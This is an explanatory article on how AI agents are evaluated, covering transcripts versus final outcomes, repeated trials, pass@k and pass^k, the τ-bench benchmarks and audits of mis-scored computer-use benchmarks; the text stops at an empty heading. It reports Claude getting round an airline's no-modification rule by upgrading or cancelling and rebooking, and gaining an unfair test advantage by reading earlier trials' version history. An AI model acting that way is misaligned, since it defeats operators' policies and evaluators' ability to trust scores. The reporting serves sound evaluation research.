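# Evaluating AI agents: transcripts, final outcomes and repeated trials

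## Transcripts, outcomes and trials defined

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools, such as a web browser or a database query, over a series of steps. The model picks an action, receives the result and picks again until it stops on its own or reaches a limit. To evaluate an agent, researchers give it test problems and score how it handles them. When a chatbot answers a single question, they can score only the answer. An agent also changes things outside the conversation, such as files, bookings and account balances. Its final message may not match those changes, so evaluators have to decide which of the two to check and how often.

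Suppose an airline customer asks an agent to move a reservation from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent makes a few calls to the booking system and replies that it has changed the flight. The reply alone doesn't show whether the reservation in the airline's database now has Thursday's date. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses nearly the same example in its January 2026 guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and the guide's definitions fit this case well.

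### The vocabulary

A *task* is one test problem with fixed inputs and criteria for success. Here it consists of the customer's request, the initial contents of the booking system, the airline's rules, and a statement of what the reservation should look like afterwards. Each attempt at the task is a *trial*, which many papers call a "run". The *transcript* is the full record of a trial: the messages, the tool calls, their results and any recorded reasoning. Other names for it are log, trace and trajectory. The *outcome* is the final state of the environment after the trial, in this case a row in a database. The agent's closing message is part of the transcript, not the outcome, even if it reports a result.

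In practice, a transcript can fall short of a full record. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) note in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that a model's reasoning appears in the log only for some models and set-ups. The agent's starting instructions come partly from the test, partly from the surrounding software and partly from the company that serves the model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that piecing these instructions together afterwards can be hard.

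The *scaffold* is the software that gives the model its tools and runs it as an agent. The *evaluation harness* is the software that sets up the tasks, runs the trials, records the transcripts and applies the *graders*, which turn a transcript or an outcome into a score. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and it also depends on the graders. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. Some of the grading was too rigid, rejecting "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…", and some task descriptions were ambiguous. After the evaluators fixed such problems and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%.

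People also write the success criteria, and they cannot foresee everything. In τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Opus 4.5 had to help customers with basic economy tickets, which the airline's policy did not allow it to modify. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account that the policy did let passengers change cabin class, and allowed flight changes on tickets in other classes, so the model upgraded the cabin and then changed the flight. Under the rubric, the correct response was to refuse, so the trials were marked down. Anthropic's guide calls the result a better solution for the user. An airline might well disagree, and Anthropic found that the model stopped doing this when the policy explicitly ruled out every way of modifying the ticket.

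### What each kind of grader can read

A grader can be a program, a language model or a person. A program that inspects only the outcome, for instance by querying the database for Thursday's date, is an *outcome check*. Programs can also read transcripts if the question is mechanical, such as whether the agent called the identity-verification tool or how many turns it took. Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they reject valid answers that their writers did not anticipate.

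A language model used as a grader, or *LLM judge*, usually reads transcripts. It can assess things that no simple rule captures, such as whether the agent explained a decision clearly. It costs more than a program and may give different verdicts on the same text. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), tells evaluators to compare a judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. People can also read the transcript and inspect the outcome, and evaluators calibrate LLM judges against their judgement. But people are slow and expensive, so they can read only a sample of a large set of transcripts.

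Most ambitious evaluations check both the outcome and the transcript. Anthropic's guide describes a refund task in which one program checks the database for a processed refund and a resolved ticket, another check confirms from the transcript that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100, and an LLM judge decides whether the agent showed empathy. The evaluator can require the agent to pass every grader or can set a threshold for the weighted total of their scores.

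A judge's ability to detect faults depends on which part of the record it receives. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this on a simulated refund desk whose payment tool, like a real one, pays out whether or not the agent has checked that the order qualifies. Mohammadi copied correct runs and inserted one fault into each copy. Four of the six types of fault, including a skipped eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. A judge that was given only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When the same model was given the whole transcript and told to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones.

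Judges with access to the transcript still made many errors. The step-by-step judge caught only 18% of the cases in which the inserted fault was an invented promise in the reply, although it could see the promise. A smaller model with the same transcripts and instructions flagged all 100 correct runs as faulty. These results cover two modest models on one artificial desk, with faults that the experimenter chose, and stronger judges may do better. The finding about the reply-only judge applies to any model, since no judge can distinguish two runs that look identical to it.

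An LLM judge can also examine more than text. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that could only read with judges that had tools to search the web or inspect the restored final state of the environment. Across 155 tasks and 516 transcripts, tools raised the average F1 score by 0.13, to 0.72. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect judge scores 1. A judge with access to the outcome is therefore still considerably less dependable than a well-written database query, where such a query is possible.

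### Evidence and repetition are separate choices

Transcripts and outcomes are two kinds of evidence about a trial. The number of trials is a separate choice, since an evaluator can read the transcript or check the final database for one trial or for fifty. Official guidance from the International Network likewise lists the number of trials and the use of an LLM judge as separate settings. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the US standards agency's draft also has a setting for trials per test item, but objects that the draft treats it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated trials to be a basic requirement, since a single success may be luck.

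In a hypothetical test, a customer wants an $80 refund for a returned jacket. The order qualifies, so the correct outcome is one $80 refund. Company policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity and check the order's eligibility before issuing a refund. The evaluator runs the task five times.

| Trial | What the agent claimed | What the database shows | Was policy followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
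| 1 | Refund issued | $80 refund | Yes |
| 2 | Refund issued | $80 refund | No, it skipped the eligibility check |
| 3 | Refund issued | No refund | Yes |
| 4 | Refund issued | $80 refund | Yes |
| 5 | Unable to issue the refund | No refund | Yes |

In trial 3, the payment tool acknowledged the request and the agent told the customer that the money was on its way. The payment system then rejected the request without notifying the agent, so the rejection does not appear in the transcript. In trial 5, the tool returned an error and the agent reported it honestly.

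Someone who reads only the transcript of trial 1 finds a careful agent that did everything right. A program that checks the five outcomes passes trials 1, 2 and 4, a success rate of 60%. An evaluator who uses both kinds of evidence on all five trials passes only 1 and 4, or 40%. An evaluator who reads all five transcripts but never opens the database also gets 60%, but passes trials 1, 3 and 4, so two methods can give the same score even when different trials pass.

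Trial 3 is a *false success*, a failed trial in which the agent reports that it completed the task. Trial 2 is a *corrupt success*, a trial with the correct outcome in which the agent broke a rule or misinformed the user. It is debatable whether trial 2 should count as a failure. Anthropic's guide says it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not anticipate. Kirgis and colleagues respond to a stronger view, that only outcomes matter in the real world and an unforeseen shortcut is itself a sign of capability. They argue that a test exists to predict how an agent will behave in use, and that an agent that takes dangerous steps to reach a right answer calls for different treatment from one that does not.

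The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the guide also treats some steps as mandatory. Anthropic's own refund task requires the identity check. A sensible approach is to grade the steps that the task's rules require and no others. If the policy doesn't specify a sequence, an agent shouldn't lose marks for looking up the order before the customer's identity. Skipping the eligibility check should count against it, because the company requires that check and in another case the order might not qualify.

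The number of trials limits how certain any of these verdicts can be. If the agent's true rate of proper refunds is 40%, a single trial can still succeed, and its transcript alone would not distinguish this agent from one that never fails. Even after five trials with two successes, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 85%. Evaluators summarise repeated trials with measures such as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all of them do.

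Such calculations assume that one trial does not affect another. Anthropic recommends starting each trial from a clean environment, and reports that in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Trials can also fail together because they share resources. Five failures caused by the same machine running out of memory are evidence of only one problem.

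### Why trials differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally picking each at random from a weighted set of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. In practice, trials at temperature zero still differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, attribute this to rounding in hardware arithmetic, the way a server groups requests, and the tools and their timing.

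In one example, a model attempted the same programming task on Django, a framework for building websites, twice at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were the same in both trials. At the 94th, the model began a plan to search for a particular piece of code in one trial and a plan to check the source code generally in the other. In the first trial, it then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

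Small differences can grow because everything the agent writes, and every tool result it receives, becomes part of the input for its next step. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that a slightly different tool response can send an agent down another path even when the model itself makes no random choices. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that each step off the usual path to a solution raised by 22.7 percentage points the probability that the next step would also be off it. Longer tasks give differences more steps in which to grow. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that, across ten runs of each of 100 tasks on four models, tasks with more steps tended to produce more distinct sequences of actions.

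Llama's runs had diverged by the second step in about half of the tasks, compared with 4 to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. However, agreement at the second step was little or no better than chance at predicting whether a model's most common answer would be right. Agents can reach the same correct result through different steps, so differences between transcripts are not by themselves evidence of unreliable outcomes.

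## τ-bench: grading the final database and repeating each task

In June 2024 Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) named after the Greek letter tau and the words "tool", "agent" and "user". Grading largely ignores the steps an agent takes and compares the database at the end of each conversation with the one a correct agent would have left. Evaluators run every task several times. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) also introduced the measure pass^k.

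### One task from start to finish

τ-bench has two imitation businesses, an online shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. There are 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline.

A second language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer. It follows an instruction, which the agent never sees, describing who the customer is and what they want and prefer. In one retail task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, Davis wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to know how much each would save. The agent has to learn all this through conversation. Like a real customer, the simulated one can read the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

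The agent reads and changes the database only through tools. The shop has fifteen tools, seven of which can change the database. The same call on the same data always has the same effect, so differences between trials come from the two language models.

The agent's starting instructions also contain the company's policy. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis can't have both. The tools enforce some rules, for instance by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules are enforced only by the agent. For example, the airline's free baggage allowance varies with membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

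Grading starts when the simulated customer ends the conversation. An annotator has already listed the changes that a correct agent would make, which for Davis is a single return of the water bottle with a refund to a particular credit card. The goal state is the database after those changes. One program checks whether the actual final database is identical to it. Another searches the agent's messages for information that the customer needed, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64", the savings in dollars from the two options. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product:

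r = r_action × r_output

An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions the savings therefore scores 0, as does one that explains both savings correctly but doesn't make the return. The second check uses part of the transcript, so τ-bench is not purely an outcome check. That check is crude, because an agent that attached the two figures to the wrong options would still pass it.

### Why different conversations can earn the same score

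Davis might mention the bottle first in one trial and the chair first in another. The agent might look up the order before the customer's profile, or ask three questions where one would do. These differences don't alter the database, so they don't affect the comparison. The program compares the whole database, so an agent that makes the right return but also cancels another order fails.

Grading the final database works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If an instruction didn't specify a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a credit card in one trial and a gift card in the next, and the program would mark a correct trial as a failure. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran the task with GPT-4 Turbo as the agent, read the transcript and removed any ambiguity they found, repeating this until they were satisfied. They also ran each retail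 task more than 40 times and examined the ones that the agent rarely or never passed.

Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of Princeton University's agent leaderboard, now warns of known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent could score 1 after issuing a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires.

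### Estimating pass^k and pass@k

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its trials are independent. Then pass^k, the probability that all k trials succeed, is p^k, and pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate both quantities from n trials of the task, of which c succeeded.

The method is to count groups. There are C(n,k) ways to pick k trials out of n (read "n choose k"), and C(c,k) of these groups contain only successes. The estimate of pass^k is the share of groups that do:

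pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

For pass@k, the evaluator counts the groups that contain only failures and subtracts their share from one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

If there are fewer than k successes, or fewer than k failures, the corresponding count is zero. Either estimate requires at least k trials of each task. The benchmark's score is the average estimate over all tasks. When k is 1, both formulas reduce to c/n, so Sierra writes pass^1 for what most people call pass@1.

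For example, an agent might succeed in six of eight trials of a task. With k = 4, the trials can form 70 groups of four, and 15 of those contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Every group contains at least one success because there are only two failures, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%.

Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average. With 6 successes in 8 trials, it gives 32%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this shortcut is equivalent to drawing four trials with replacement, so the same success can count twice or more within a group, even though it is evidence of only one success.

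Squaring the observed success rate overestimates pass^2 on average, as a coin-flip task with two trials shows. The true pass^2 is 25%. Both trials fail a quarter of the time, exactly one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed rate gives 0%, 25% and 100% in these cases, for a weighted average of 37.5%. Counting the share of two-trial groups in which both trials succeed gives 0%, 0% and 100%, which averages to the correct 25%. Counting groups is also correct on average for any number of trials n and group size k, because each group of k different trials has probability p^k of being all successes, and overlap between groups doesn't change the expected value of their average.

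In the example with eight trials, 32% would be the right answer if the agent's true success rate were 75%. But the evaluator knows only the observed rate, which will be too high in some experiments and too low in others. Raising that rate to the fourth power produces larger errors when it is too high than when it is too low. If an agent with a true rate of 75% repeated the eight-trial experiment many times, the shortcut would average 39%, while the group-counting estimate would average the true 32%.

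| Successes in 8 trials | pass^4 by counting groups | Observed rate to the fourth power | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0.4% | 79% |
| 4 | 1% | 6% | 99% |
| 6 | 21% | 32% | 100% |
| 7 | 50% | 59% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The estimate is right on average, but it is very noisy for a single task. With eight trials, one failure halves the estimate of pass^4, and a second more than halves it again. The average over a hundred tasks is much steadier. If the agent succeeds in all eight trials, the formula gives 100%, but the agent may still sometimes fail at the task.

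### What an average success rate hides

An agent could have a pass@1 of 50% on each of two sets of tasks. In one set, it has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. In the other, it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Every task is a coin flip | Half always pass, half never do |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass^4 | 6% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 94% | 50% |

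Pass@1 cannot distinguish these two very different agents. The example also shows why evaluators must calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Raising the overall 50% to the fourth power gives 6% for both sets, which is 44 percentage points too low for the second.

Repeated trials provide no information about tasks outside the set. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of varying difficulty with 20 trials each. Treating the 400 results as coming from 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate on tasks of that kind, but the correct figure was 7.3 points. More trials would have made the estimated success rate on those 20 tasks more precise, but an evaluator who wants to know about customer service in general also needs more tasks.

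### Choosing between pass@k and pass^k

pass@k is the right measure when someone can recognise a good attempt and throw the others away cheaply. A programmer can ask for ten versions of a function, run the tests on each and keep one that passes, and nine failures cost only some computing time. Without a reliable way to pick out the success, a high pass@k is of little practical use.

A customer-service agent gets one attempt with each customer, and it can't undo a wrongly cancelled flight by trying again. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for this kind of work, but a company may not need it. If each customer makes one request and the tasks resemble the real requests, pass@1 already gives the share of customers the agent will serve correctly. Two agents with the same pass@1 will then fail the same number of people on average.

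The pass^k metric adds information about how failures are distributed across tasks. If an agent always fails at certain kinds of request, the company can send those to its staff and trust the agent with the rest, but if every request has an even chance of failing, there is no safe portion to hand over. A full list of success rates by task would give the company the same information in more detail, and pass^k is best understood as a one-number summary of that list. The metric matters more directly if the same customer repeatedly makes the same sort of request.

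Pass@k and pass^k scores are hard to interpret unless k is reported. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks that the agent can solve at all, while pass^k falls towards the share that it solves every time. A developer can therefore make an agent look better by reporting pass@k with a large k or pass^k with a small k.

Milletarì and Kundu give an example where the choice of metric changes the conclusion. They compared the model Qwen3.8-27B before and after additional training, on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. The training raised pass@1 in all five, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. At k = 20, pass^k was also higher after training, but pass@k was almost unchanged, so someone who looked only at pass@20 would conclude that the training had achieved almost nothing. They interpret these results to mean that training mostly made the model more consistent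 on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and did little to extend the range of tasks it could solve.

### The 2024 results

The original results are now mainly of historical interest. In the conference version of *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best. It passed 61% of retail trials and 35% of airline trials, an average of 48% when the two domains are weighted equally. Its pass^8 on retail tasks was under 25%.

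That last figure shows that GPT-4o was unreliable, but also that its chance of success varied from task to task. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had always solved 61% of the tasks and never solved the rest, its pass^8 would have been 61%. The actual figure lies between the two, so GPT-4o probably solved some tasks nearly every time and a large group of others only in some trials. Some of the variation between trials came from the simulated customer. The evaluators set its temperature to 1 and the agent's to 0, so the customer worded the same request differently each time.

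The scores don't explain why the agent failed, so the researchers read transcripts. They took one GPT-4o trial of each retail task and examined the 40 that had failed. Four failed because of typos or ambiguities in the instructions. In 20 of the other 36, the agent put a wrong detail in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In nine, it took the wrong kind of action, usually because it had misunderstood a rule. In one of these, the customer wanted to exchange two items, and the agent exchanged the first without the second, although the policy included a warning that the exchange tool works only once per order. In the remaining seven, the agent dealt with only part of the request.

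Removing the whole policy from GPT-4o's instructions lowered its pass^1 from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks, but only from 61% to 57% on the retail tasks. Most of the retail successes evidently came from using the tools in a common-sense way. A good retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows the rules it has been given, and the airline score is better evidence, at least where the tasks themselves are sound.

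### τ²-bench and customers who can act

Scores rose quickly. In a review of the benchmark's first year, Sierra reported that the best models had exceeded 80% pass^1 in retail but were still inconsistent over repeated trials. In Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, that 2026 model scored 79.5% on the airline tasks that remain after removing the faulty ones. This isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 35% on all 50 tasks, but the difference is probably too large to come only from removing faulty tasks.

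In June 2025 Sierra published a successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which adds a third business, a telephone company. The simulated customer now has tools too, on an imitation phone. The agent can switch on roaming in the company's system, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to talk the customer through it.

The researchers built these tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a program that creates it, a tool call that repairs it and a test of the final state, such as whether the phone has a connection. Combining the faults produced 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers chose 114. A program confirmed that each task is solved when all its listed repairs are in place, and not before. This method removes much of the hand annotation that the first τ-bench depended on.

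The grading also changed. An agent passes a telecom task if the final state satisfies the tests. The database does not have to match a single goal state, so several endings can be acceptable. But an agent can also make an unrelated change, which the grader will miss unless one of the tests covers it.

Barres and colleagues ran each task four times. GPT-4.1 had a pass^1 of 74% in retail, 56% at the airline and 34% in telecom. When they gave the agent control of the customer's phone instead of having it guide the customer, pass^1 in telecom was about 20 points higher for both GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pass^1 of 49% in telecom, about the same as at the airline, but its pass^k fell faster in telecom as k increased. This is a real but milder case of the two sets of tasks with equal averages. One trial of every task in the three businesses cost about $40, so four trials were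 affordable, at least for these models.

The simulated customer is a weak point because its mistakes can make the agent fail. Yao and colleagues examined 50 failed airline trials for each of several ways of simulating the customer, and attributed no more than 4% of the failures to the customer. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 100 airline conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both parts. The simulated customer made an error in 47% of the conversations, and in 13% of conversations the error made the task impossible. GPT-4.1 failed about 44% of airline trials, so errors of this kind might account for more than a quarter of its failures. The two teams used different models and review methods, so it's hard to say which figure is closer to the truth for the benchmark as people use it today.

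Such errors lower pass^k more than pass^1. If the customer ruined 13% of trials at random, a perfect agent would have a pass^1 of 87% but a pass^4 of only 57%. In telecom, where the phone's limited controls constrain what the customer can do, 6% of the 50 conversations the reviewers checked had an error this serious. At that rate, a perfect agent's pass^4 would be about 78%.

The telecom tasks soon became easy for the best models. By spring 2026, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects published scores, listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. At 99.3%, pass^4 is at least about 97% however the failures are distributed, so repeating the tasks now adds little information. Scores this high also suggest that errors by the simulated customer now spoil far fewer trials than they did in 2025.

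### τ³-bench and the latest scores

Sierra responded with *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, which added a bank where the agent must search 698 documents for the policies and procedures. The release also corrected many of the older tasks and added a spoken version of the benchmark. The best voice agents passed between 26% and 38% of tasks amid noise, accents and interruptions, while a text agent with reasoning passed about 85%. Harbor's *tau3-bench*, a runnable copy of the text version, has 375 tasks across the four businesses.

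In the banking tasks, the agent may have to find a tool's name in a document before it can use the tool. A customer who disputes a payment may need the agent to freeze a card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The grader still checks whether the right updates reached the database, regardless of how convincing the conversation sounds. The database comparison also catches changes the customer didn't ask for. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update from May 2026, describes models that made every expected change and then added an unrequested one, such as a fraud dispute on top of a replacement card.

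When the banking tasks came out, the best model, GPT-5.2, had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. Giving the agent exactly the documents it needed raised the best pass^1 only to about 40%, so finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Dividing pass^4 by pass^1 gives the probability that, after one success, three more trials of the same task would also succeed. This rose from 36% to 55%, so the newer model was more consistent and also succeeded more often. Part of the gain may have come from the setup, since in the later tests Sierra let each model choose among several search methods and gave it the maximum reasoning effort.

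The most recent scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks independently of the developers. At the start of December 2026, its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* had Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, Grok 4.6 second with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 third with 50.5%. Gaps of less than a point are too small to rank these three. The page doesn't give pass^k, so readers can't tell whether the leading models solve the same half of the tasks in every trial or a different half each time. Newer models may be missing, because in September Artificial Analysis replaced the banking tasks in its main index with a broader test of office work.

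Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench*, from September 2026, tests whether a model can build a customer-service agent from a company's scattered records. The finished agent then faces hidden tests in the style of τ-bench. The best model working alone, Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of these tests. In its announcement, Sierra calls the original question, whether a model can be a reliable customer-service agent, "table stakes now". That is fair for telecom, but in banking the best model Sierra had tested by May succeeded in all four attempts on only about a fifth of the tasks.

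## Computer-use benchmarks: when the outcome check gives the wrong verdict

τ-bench uses databases built for the benchmark, so the correct ending for each task can be defined in advance. This is harder for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by reading the screen, clicking and typing. A request to change a setting or find a restaurant can have several good endings, and a website may change after the benchmark comes out. An outcome check can then fail an agent that did the task, or pass one that didn't.

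### An audit of 150 failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues examined 150 trials that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They used public recordings that contained the reasoning, action and screenshot for each step, rather than running agents themselves. They spread the sample across different agents and, for desktop tasks, different applications.

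Annotators gave each trial one of four labels. In a genuine failure, the agent did not complete the task and a human grader would also have rejected its work. In an "evaluator false negative", the agent completed the task but the check rejected it. In a broken task, no agent could have succeeded, for instance because the software prevented it. The fourth label was for recordings that didn't contain enough evidence to decide.

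Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 trials independently. For each genuine failure, they also chose a cause, such as a bad plan or a click in the wrong place. They disagreed on 74 trials, but they differed on the label itself in only about 11. Two groups of people then reviewed those 74 trials, plus 30 on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' answers or each other's. If the two groups agreed, their label was final, and a majority vote settled the rest. For the 46 trials that nobody reviewed, the researchers kept the label that both models had chosen.

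They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 22%. The check had rejected valid work in 16 trials (10.7%), and the task was broken in seven (4.7%).

| Benchmark | What the check inspects | Trials | Valid work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of a virtual computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
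| WebArena | The agent's answer, the page address and the page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, with visual checks added | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | The agent's answer, compared with a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in a company's database | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

WebArena's tasks take place on imitation websites. All five of its wrong verdicts came from matching the text of an answer. In one case, the agent had to list which of the top ten posts in a forum about books recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five such posts, but the check marked its answer wrong.

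OSWorld's checks mostly went wrong when an agent reached a valid result in a way the check didn't cover. One of its tasks was also impossible. The agent was asked for the computer's battery percentage, but it was working on a virtual machine where the folder in which Linux lists power supplies was empty.

AssistantBench tests agents on the live web, and the web environment caused the problem there. An agent looking for a place to eat got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo, then tried Google and got a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to block programs.

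The audit found no wrong verdicts on WorkArena, which uses ServiceNow, a commercial system for office requests and records. In one trial correctly marked as a failure, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Like τ-bench's check, WorkArena's reads specific fields in a database, which probably helps. But the sample is small. Zero errors in 24 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, and five errors in 23 trials is compatible with a rate between 10% and 42%. The audit is good evidence that wrong verdicts are common on such benchmarks, but only weak evidence about which benchmark has the most.

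The overall figure of 15.3% also depends partly on who judges the recordings, and its confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. On the 104 trials that all four annotators labelled, Claude marked 8% of the verdicts as wrong, GPT-5.5 and one group of people each marked 13.5%, and the other group marked 20%. These trials were harder to label than average because they included every case on which the models had disagreed.

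Dong and colleagues also had the two models label the trials again without screenshots. GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13. The number of wrongly rejected solutions they found fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude. Someone using either model to audit these benchmarks from text logs alone would therefore have missed around 40% of the wrongly rejected solutions that the same model found with screenshots.

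Every trial in the sample had failed, so the audit could not detect false passes, and correcting the errors it found can only raise scores. The audit therefore does not show that computer-use agents are better than their benchmarks suggest. Showing that would require a matching audit of passes, which the researchers leave to others.

### Valid work that other checks rejected

Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing published research, rose from 42% to 95%, but only about 17 of those 53 points came from correcting wrong verdicts. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post from the team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard, attributes the rise to two changes. Replacing the team's own scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score from 42% to 78% under the original grading. Fixing the grading then raised it to 95%.

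The main grading fault came from how the check allowed for results that vary a little from one run to the next. When the team built the benchmark, it reproduced each paper three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range predicted from those three results. But some papers give exactly the same number every time, so the range shrank to a single value and the check rejected answers that differed only by tiny rounding errors. The team corrected for this and for the ambiguous questions, and dropped one task because the original paper's dataset was no longer online.

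Opus 4.5 failed ten of the 45 tasks before these corrections and two afterwards, so most of its apparent failures were due to faults in the benchmark. The team says the grading faults went unnoticed because the best agents scored around 20% when it wrote the tasks, and at that level few got far enough to reveal them.

The same thing should happen on any benchmark as agents improve. Suppose seven of 100 tasks are impossible. Those seven make up about 12% of the failures of an agent that fails 60 tasks, but half the failures of a better agent that fails only 14. The recordings for four of the five benchmarks in the July audit came from a collection published in 2025, so wrong verdicts could well make up more than 15% of today's agents' failures on those tasks.

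Corrections can also distort a comparison if evaluators apply them to only one agent. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists two scores for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, 78% from automatic grading and 95% after manual checking. The other entries have only automatic scores. Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in the same scaffold, and the fair comparison is with Opus 4.5's 78% because both scores are automatic.

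Careful checking before release reduces wrong verdicts but does not eliminate them. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a set of physics research tasks, the people who wrote each task read GPT-6 Astra's transcripts and output files and explained why it had failed. A second team then checked their explanations. Nine of 168 trials turned out to have been marked as failures despite correct results. The researchers say that finding such errors takes time and expertise in the subject, which helps explain why few benchmarks are checked this way.

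Some faulty checks penalise one kind of agent more than another. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, had several tasks that told the agent to reach a stated score but required it to exceed that score to pass. According to Anthropic, Claude models stopped at the target, as instructed, and failed, while models that ignored the stated goal and kept optimising did better. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) removed 15 of the full set of 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40, usually because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat.

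The flight-booking tasks in τ²-bench had a similar effect. The system card for Opus 4.5, the technical report Anthropic published with the model, describes two ways around the ban on changing basic economy tickets. One was to upgrade the cabin first. In the other, the model cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification". The check marked both as failures.

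Whether these verdicts were wrong is debatable. Anthropic's guide for engineers praises the cabin upgrade as a better solution for the user, but the system card says such behaviour conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. An agent that helps customers get around its employer's rules may not be doing its job. The stronger criticism is that the task's rule was ambiguous, so the score depended on how an agent read it.

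Anthropic then corrected this and several other faults in the airline tasks and ran three of its models on both versions. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70%, and the older Opus 4.1 scored 63%. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8%, Sonnet 4.5 77.4% and Opus 4.1 77.9%. Because of the faults, the original scores did not show Opus 4.5's ten-point lead over Sonnet 4.5, and they put Opus 4.1 about seven points behind Sonnet 4.5 when the two were nearly level on the corrected tasks. Anthropic benefits from corrections that raise its own scores, but it submitted the changes to the benchmark's developers and advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

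### Passes that a weak check gives away

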